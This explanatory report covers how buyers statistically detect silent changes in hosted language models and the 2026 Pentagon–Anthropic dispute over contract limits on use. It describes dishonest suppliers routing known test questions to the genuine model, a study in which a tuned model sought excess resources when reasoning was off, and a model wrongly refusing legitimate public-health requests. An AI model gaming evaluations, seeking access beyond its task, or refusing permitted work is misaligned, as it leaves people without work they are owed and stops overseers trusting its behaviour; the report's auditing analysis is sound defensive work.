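The General Services Administration's clause lets an agency test a hosted model, but an agency that complains must still show that the model got worse and that the difference is not chance. It can't rely on the supplier to notice first. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts how faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude Sonnet 4's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16 percent of requests at their peak. If a fault affecting that share of requests cut accuracy on them from 90 to 71 percent, overall accuracy would fall by only about three points, but an enquiry line handling 50,000 enquiries a month would give about 1,500 more wrong answers each month.

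### What the buyer can see

A buyer of a hosted model sees the text it returns, the name the supplier gives it and how long each answer took. Some services also return token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and before each one it calculates how likely every possible token is. These probabilities reveal much more about the model than its text does, but few buyers get them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23 percent of 710 services on the OpenRouter gateway returned them.

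A hosted model's name is weak evidence that the model has not changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that the developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They examined nine developers and found that none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one in the developer's published safety tests. Such a check is possible, since Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents.

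Speed is a weak clue too. A smaller or compressed model usually answers faster, but so does the same model when few people are using it.

A buyer may also need permission to test the model. Six of the nine developers had terms that forbid benchmarking or that a lawyer could read as forbidding it. The federal clause should override such terms, but other buyers need a contract term that allows testing.

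### GPT-4's changed answers

The best-known study of a changing model is Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The June version ignored the instruction to work step by step, so its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called almost every number composite, which was correct for half of them. Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

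The first version of the study by Chen and colleagues used only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not. Chen and colleagues then included composites in a revised study and still found a large fall in accuracy. The two results probably differ because Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, including even numbers, which are easy to spot, while Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no prime factor below 30.

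A buyer's test set needs a realistic mix of correct answers. If the correct answer is always "yes, you are eligible", a model that starts saying yes to everyone will appear to improve.

The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less to the buyer than to the researchers. Chen and colleagues also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent, which *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites as evidence of drift. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had only added ordinary text around the code, but an agency whose software ran the code automatically would still have had a broken system. The distinction does affect the remedy, because new instructions may restore a lost behaviour in a day. A contract could therefore let the supplier cure a failure by rewriting the instructions, as long as the system then passes the same test.

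### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a benefits assistant answers 90 percent of questions correctly when the agency accepts it and 87 percent after an update. The simplest test is to give each version its own random set of questions and compare the scores. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the agency must test each version on about 1,770 questions. With 200 questions each, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the scores by about three points, so the test would detect the fall only about 15 percent of the time.

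Asking both versions the same questions makes the test much cheaper, because it removes the luck of one version getting harder questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision. How much it saves depends on how often one version is right where the other is wrong:

| Design | Questions each version answers |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 1,770 |
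| Same questions; one version right and the other wrong on 12% | 1,040 |
| Same questions; one right and the other wrong on 7% | 600 |

In the last row, the update breaks 30 of 600 answers and repairs 12. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't show which version is better, so experts need to judge only the answers that differ in substance. If software can reliably pick those out, experts judge about 42 pairs, which takes around seven hours at five minutes an answer. Judging all the answers in the first design would take almost 300 hours.

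Some disagreement is noise, because a model may answer the same question differently twice. The agency can reduce the noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the smallest difference that a 164-question coding test can detect is about 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

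Related questions increase the margin of error. When Miller accounted for the fact that many questions in a reading test shared a passage, the margin tripled, as if the test had a ninth as many questions.

### Checking month after month

An agency that runs 12 independent monthly checks, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in the year. About half of the false alarms would show an improvement, but the agency would still have a 26 percent chance of wrongly accusing the supplier at least once. Comparing every month with the same stored baseline makes the checks less independent, because an unusually good baseline result will make the supplier look worse every month.

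The agency can keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5 percent by demanding stronger evidence each month, but this raises the simplest test from 1,770 to about 3,100 questions per version. Repeating any failed check with new questions, and acting only if both checks fail, usually takes fewer questions.

A sequential test lets the agency stop as soon as the evidence is clear. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the modern form of these tests as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the agency starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each question that only one version gets right. It multiplies its money by 10/7 when the new version is wrong and by 4/7 when the old version is wrong. If nothing has changed, either version is equally likely to be the wrong one, so the odds are fair and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40.

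In the example with 7 percent disagreement, the agency could raise an alarm if its $1 stake grew to $40 and stop the test if it fell below 20 cents. It would then need about 450 questions on average if accuracy had fallen by three points, and about 250 if nothing had changed, instead of a fixed 600. Some runs would take more than 600, so the agency would need spare questions. Starting again with $1 every month would bring back the problem of repeated false alarms. Carrying the money forward keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 in 40 over the whole contract, but the agency may have lost most of its stake by the time the model changes.

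Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* and tried it on three open models. They removed each model's safety training in stages to make ten altered versions, and software scored how toxic the answers were. With up to 2,000 answers, the test caught even the least altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 almost 80 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 5 percent. The user can also set a tolerance so that a small shift does not raise an alarm. This suits a contract better than a test for any difference, since a buyer rarely wants to penalise a harmless change.

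### Comparing the text itself

Unlike the tests above, a two-sample test doesn't need anyone to decide which answers are right. It takes answers from two sources and checks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers had the same token or character, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In trials on models they had compressed or watermarked themselves, the test caught the change 77.4 percent of the time in the median case.

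They then tested 31 hosted copies of Meta's Llama models, sold by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Because Meta publishes the weights, they could run the genuine model for comparison. Eleven of the 31 copies differed from it, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's copy of the smallest model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose copies all passed. He disclosed this, and Together did not see the results before publication.)

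A hosted model can produce a different distribution of text from the promised model without giving worse answers. On a coding task, the size of the difference explained only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy gaps. Detecting a difference is therefore good evidence that a supplier is not serving the model it promised, but weak evidence that callers are worse off.

The test can also miss a deliberate substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the genuine one. When 20 percent came from the compressed model, the test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, no more often than for an honest supplier. Standard benchmarks did no better at exposing compression. On one, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its compressed version 77.8 percent. A dishonest supplier could also recognise well-known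 test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

An audit can also wrongly flag an honest supplier. Suppliers choose settings such as how randomly the model picks its words, usually without documenting them, and *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an audit against a single reference copy can mistake those choices for a substituted model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit designed to avoid this. It flagged a different underlying model 78 percent of the time and a small change in randomness only 8 percent of the time, but it also flagged 61 percent of changes in how long the same model reasons before answering.

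A buyer may well want that last alarm. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. He tested whether the model would take more resources or access than its task required. When it could reason first, it answered no differently from a copy trained on sound advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than that copy. An agency that tests only with reasoning on could therefore miss a change that emerges when the supplier shortens the reasoning to save money.

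Kaplan also compared each model with itself before looking for drift, to learn how much results vary by chance. Any agency can do this cheaply before the contract starts. It would also show whether a test is too small. With his set of 35 harmful requests, he could reliably detect a fall in the refusal rate only if it was at least 11 to 23 percentage points.

### Watching for any change at all

Where a service returns token probabilities, the buyer can use a far more sensitive check. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average several replies from each period and test whether the averages differ by more than chance. In trials, the method could detect the change from a single step of further training.

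The table compares it with three alternatives, at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The last column shows the chance that the method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Method | What it reads | A year of hourly sampling | Chance of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Answers | $332 | 88% |
| Two-sample text test | Answers | $146 | 67% |
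| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | 92% |
| Tied tokens | First token only | $2.20 | 90% |

The last row comes from the later study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, which used a larger set of altered models. Its method does not need probabilities. At the least random setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes begins with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers found such prompts for 78 percent of 131 commercial services, so the method cannot be used on every service.

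Both methods found changes in commercial services. The probability check followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or almost one per service per year. None were at OpenAI, and 34 involved open models, which buyers might expect to be the most stable. Nobody outside the companies could confirm the suspected changes. The researchers asked four companies, but two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The tied-token check followed 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirms one, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

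These checks don't show whether a change is an improvement or a decline, or whether it comes from a new model or new hardware. A contract that fined a supplier for every alarm would penalize routine maintenance. An agency would do better to run the checks daily and use an alarm to trigger an accuracy test, which costs more but measures something the agency cares about.

### Putting the test in the contract

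These terms would suit the benefits assistant. The numbers are invented but follow from the calculations above.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The accepted version's answers to 10,800 questions, with a record of its instructions, filters, randomness and reasoning settings |
| Test set | 18 sets of 600 questions drawn from past enquiries, each used for one check |
| Custodian | An independent testing body holds the questions, stored answers and grading rules |
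| Early warning | If a daily automatic check signals a change two days running, the supplier explains it within five working days; it owes no money |
| Monthly check | Fails if the current version scores at least two points below the baseline and chance would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time |
| Repeat | After a failure, the custodian runs a new set within ten days; the supplier owes a credit only if both fail |
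| Disputes | An independent expert regrades the contested answers, and the losing side pays |

Under these terms, the chance of a wrong penalty over a year is below 1 percent. The agency would catch a real fall of three points about 64 percent of the time in the first month and 87 percent by the second. Detection is somewhat slower, but the supplier will find the evidence hard to dispute.

An independent custodian should hold the test set, not the supplier. If the agency holds it alone, the supplier can claim that staff changed the questions or graded them harshly. The custodian should send the questions through the agency's ordinary account, mixed with real enquiries, so that the supplier can't easily give them special treatment. The supplier could still see the questions in advance even if each set is used only once, because the accepted version has to answer all 18 sets at the start.

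The custodian should store full answers as well as scores, so that if it replaces the grading software, it can regrade both versions' answers with the same tool. When the benefit rules change, it should drop the affected questions from the comparison, because otherwise an unchanged model would seem to get worse.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed test set whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change, so the contract should allow extra checks beyond the monthly ones. *RADE* (2026) adds a cheap measure that needs no expert, the share of requests for which the type of response changes, for example from answering to passing the caller to a person. This measure misses changes in what the answer says, but it would quickly reveal a new filter that blocks questions about disability.

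Requiring the loser to pay is reasonable here because a retest needs only about seven hours of expert judging. It would be less fair in a dispute over a one-point fall, which would take about 5,500 questions and more than 60 hours to test, even with the same 7 percent disagreement. The contract should therefore limit credits to falls that its test can detect, and require each report to include the size of fall the check could have missed. If the two versions score equally on 600 questions, the result rules out only falls of more than about two points, so the supplier can't fairly present it as proof that nothing changed.

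### Changes that stay hidden

A determined supplier can still defeat tests based on answers by substituting a cheaper model for a small share of requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, cautions that passing such a test doesn't prove a seller is serving the right model. Cai and colleagues suggest running the model in a sealed area of the chip, which can prove to the buyer which software and weights it contains. In their trial, this reduced a busy server's output by about 3 percent. The buyer can't impose this from outside, so the contract would have to require it. It would also prove only which model ran, not whether its answers were good.

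Rare failures are harder to detect, even with an honest supplier, because a monthly check is as likely to miss them as an acceptance test of the same size. Reliably telling a rate of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 questions for each version. The cheap checks on token probabilities can't measure rare failures, but they can help show whether the model or its settings have changed. If neither has, the rate of failure on the same kinds of enquiry probably hasn't either.

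## The Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI: contract limits on use

In the earlier cases, a government agency was trying to control what its supplier did, but in 2026 an AI supplier tried to control what a government did with its product. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding that they should. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department still rejected the limits because it did not want a company ruling out lawful uses in advance. The dispute was therefore largely about residual control, the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open.

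### From agreement to ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes events that the two sides mostly do not dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work was looser than Anthropic's commercial policy, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it had always banned the two disputed uses. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, a month after OpenAI received one of the same size.

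That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

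The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for Hegseth's order. The formal designation reached Anthropic on March 4. That day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a deal. On March 5 the department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

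### Two designations, two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law aimed at covert sabotage.

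The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25, holding that the Secretary had not exceeded his authority under the law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

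Neither ruling requires the department to buy Claude, and it has largely stopped doing so. In June, Michael said the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reported. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The litigation will therefore decide how severely the government may punish a supplier for insisting on a term, but probably not whether the term would have been enforceable.

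### The words in OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban and published excerpts the next day. The main sentence allowed "all lawful purposes". Other sentences tied the use of autonomous weapons and the handling of Americans' private information to existing laws and department policies. On March 2, after criticism, OpenAI announced further wording that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate modification to the agreement to use the service.

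These are the main kinds of limit that appeared in the dispute:

| Kind of limit | Example | What the department could still do | Who could loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Anthropic's policy: no mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Anything else the policy allows | Anthropic |
| Ban on intentional use | OpenAI's March wording on domestic surveillance | Work that collects Americans' data by accident | Both parties |
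| Reference to existing rules | OpenAI's February wording: no independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Whatever those rules allow | Congress, or the department where the rule is its own |
| Statement of intent | The spokesman's remark that the department had no interest in either use | Anything lawful | The department, at any time |
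| Technical safeguard | Filters that OpenAI runs and configures itself | Whatever the filters let through | OpenAI |

The reference to existing rules is a weaker limit than it appears, because the department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI argued that its contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing. The excerpt dates the directive in its passage on testing, but the sentence about human control mentions only what policy "requires", which a lawyer could read as including later changes to the policy.

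OpenAI's March wording on surveillance is stronger. US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers, and it is disputed how far the law restricts this. A promise not to track people deliberately with such data therefore does more than repeat the law. But the main sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that it only restates them. The wording also covers only intentional surveillance, which leaves out one of the worries Amodei had raised with Michael by email, that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

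### The government's argument

The government holds that Congress, the courts and the President decide what the military may do. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the authority belongs to the Commander-in-Chief, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Amodei did not dispute this, and had written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The government then argues that a supplier that bans a lawful use gives itself what Michael called an "operational veto". This is only partly true, because the ban covers one company's product. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A ban becomes something like a veto once the department depends on the model and can't replace it quickly. The Department of Veterans Affairs was in that position with Oracle.

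The government also argues that troops can't wait for a supplier's permission. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, this is the government's best point about the contract itself, because case-by-case permission from a company is a bad arrangement for a military operation. The parties should have agreed any exceptions in advance or done without them.

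The last premise is that Anthropic might use its technical control to enforce its views. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a copy once the department has deployed it. The government offered nothing to rebut this, and instead argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

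Lin observed that this worry applies to every AI supplier and that the department tests each version before using it. The appeals judges were more sympathetic to the worry. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao said at the May hearing, "This is a fundamental black box." Rao has a point about the technology, since an ordinary test would probably miss a change that appears only in rare situations. Lin relied on the government's failure to produce evidence that its tests were inadequate, which does not prove that the tests work.

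But the fear of hidden changes doesn't come from the contract terms. A supplier that had accepted "all lawful uses" could hide the same change, and the government conceded in a filing that its concern existed regardless of its contractual rights. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the department no longer trusted it. According to The Jerusalem Post, the government says it lost trust because the company refused its terms, not because of the company's views on AI safety. That is hard to accept because Michael's memo repeatedly cites Anthropic's statements to the press.

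### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argues first that it knows where its models fail because it trains and tests them. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from this knowledge, not from doubting the department's expertise in running operations.

The next step in the argument for banning Claude's use in autonomous weapons is that it is not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The department could check this claim about performance, and the claim could stop being true with the next model, so it doesn't justify a permanent ban. A ban that lasts until a model passes an acceptance test for that use would fit the argument better. The parties would still have to agree on the test and on who judges it, which would be difficult for a weapon that has to work in conditions nobody can rehearse.

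Amodei made a different argument about surveillance, writing that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An analyst could never read all the phone locations, purchases and public posts that can be lawfully obtained, but a model could turn them into a profile of each person. This may well be a good reason for Congress to change the law. But Anthropic's knowledge of its models gives it no special authority over what the limits on surveillance should be, so the government's point about elected authorities is strongest here.

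Anthropic replies that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, as long as the customer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical systems reserves control over lawful uses. That objection supports replacing the supplier, which the department could have done without the designation.

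The designation could also cost Anthropic far more than any contract remedy would have. The company estimated that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the maximum value of its agreement. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real concerns about a vendor's reliability but found serious legal problems with the government's response. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk. A supplier that expects this treatment may accept terms it considers unsafe, or stay out of defence work.

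### What a contract can govern

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, pointed out that the first contract excerpt OpenAI published gave the company no free-standing right to prohibit a lawful use. In Lawfare in March, she argued more generally that procurement is a poor way to make rules for military AI. Officials and companies negotiate the terms largely out of public view. The terms bind only the parties and work only if someone can enforce them.

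The events support her, since Anthropic's ban stopped applying to most of the department's AI work as soon as the department changed suppliers. When several companies sell similar models, the buyer can choose the one with the loosest terms, so a limit that matters to the public has to be in a law that covers them all. Contracts are better suited to questions about a particular product, such as which tasks the supplier has tested it for, which version runs, and what happens when it refuses a request. They can also specify who decides about a new use during a dispute, which these parties never settled.

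### A limit the supplier cannot check

Even if the department had accepted Anthropic's ban, the company could hardly have known whether the department was complying. Lin describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that a monitor in Claude Gov gave them, and the monitor could not block anything.

Anthropic could only ask how the military used Claude. Michael's memo lists among its reasons that someone at the company had questioned Claude's use in an operation. An Anthropic executive had apparently raised the matter with another of the department's software suppliers. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, but the question still counted against it. A supplier that can neither check how its product is used nor ask about it cannot enforce a limit on that use.

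Even if Anthropic had learned of a breach, its remedies would have been weak. It supplied much of the work through other companies, and a subcontractor generally can't sue the government directly over the main contract. The evidence would probably have been classified. Anthropic's realistic option would have been to withhold its next model, while the department kept using the old one.

The parties could have given the checking to someone they both accepted, such as the department's inspector general or an auditor with a security clearance. That person would read a sample of the logs and tell the supplier only whether it contained a prohibited use. The check would still depend on the department keeping honest logs, and a small sample would probably miss a rare misuse.

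OpenAI, by contrast, said it would run its models in the cloud under its own safety controls, with cleared employees involved. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. If the arrangement works as OpenAI described, the company can see more of how the department uses its models than Anthropic could, and has more power to interfere. In that case, the risk of a supplier switching something off does not easily explain why the department treated the two companies differently.

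### When the model refuses

Developers can also train a limit into the model, so that it declines prohibited requests wherever it runs, without anyone having to detect a breach or go to court. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would not force the company to make a model do something the model had refused to do.

A model decides whether to refuse based on the text it receives, and it usually can't verify who is asking or under what authority. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its legitimate requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to correct this, but a military unit might not have time to wait for a fix.

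Suppose a department sends 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are for a prohibited use. A model that refuses 99 percent of the prohibited requests and 0.5 percent of the others will block 99 and wrongly refuse about 500, so about five in six refusals would be mistakes. A 99 percent refusal rate is optimistic for surveillance, because a user can split the work into small requests that each look harmless. A user might profile a million people by sending a million requests, each to summarise one file.

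A trained refusal is also a decision that the supplier makes alone, possibly without announcing it. The government told Lin it was worried about "undisclosed guardrails", according to Parloff, who reported on the hearing. This is a reasonable concern for any buyer, and a contract can do something about it. It could require the supplier to list the kinds of request its model will refuse, warrant that it has added no others on purpose, and correct a mistaken refusal within a fixed number of hours. The buyer could then measure the refusal rate on its own past requests before accepting each version. (The General Services Administration instead tried, in its March draft clause, to bar refusals based on a supplier's policies.)

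If a use arises that neither side foresaw, the contract could let the buyer keep using its current version of the model for, say, 180 days while the two negotiate. The supplier could not disable that version, but it would not have to provide a new one for a use it objects to. The buyer would then have time to find a replacement. Such a term would not have satisfied Hegseth, who wanted unrestricted access for every lawful purpose, and it would not have stopped the department from using Claude for surveillance during the negotiations.
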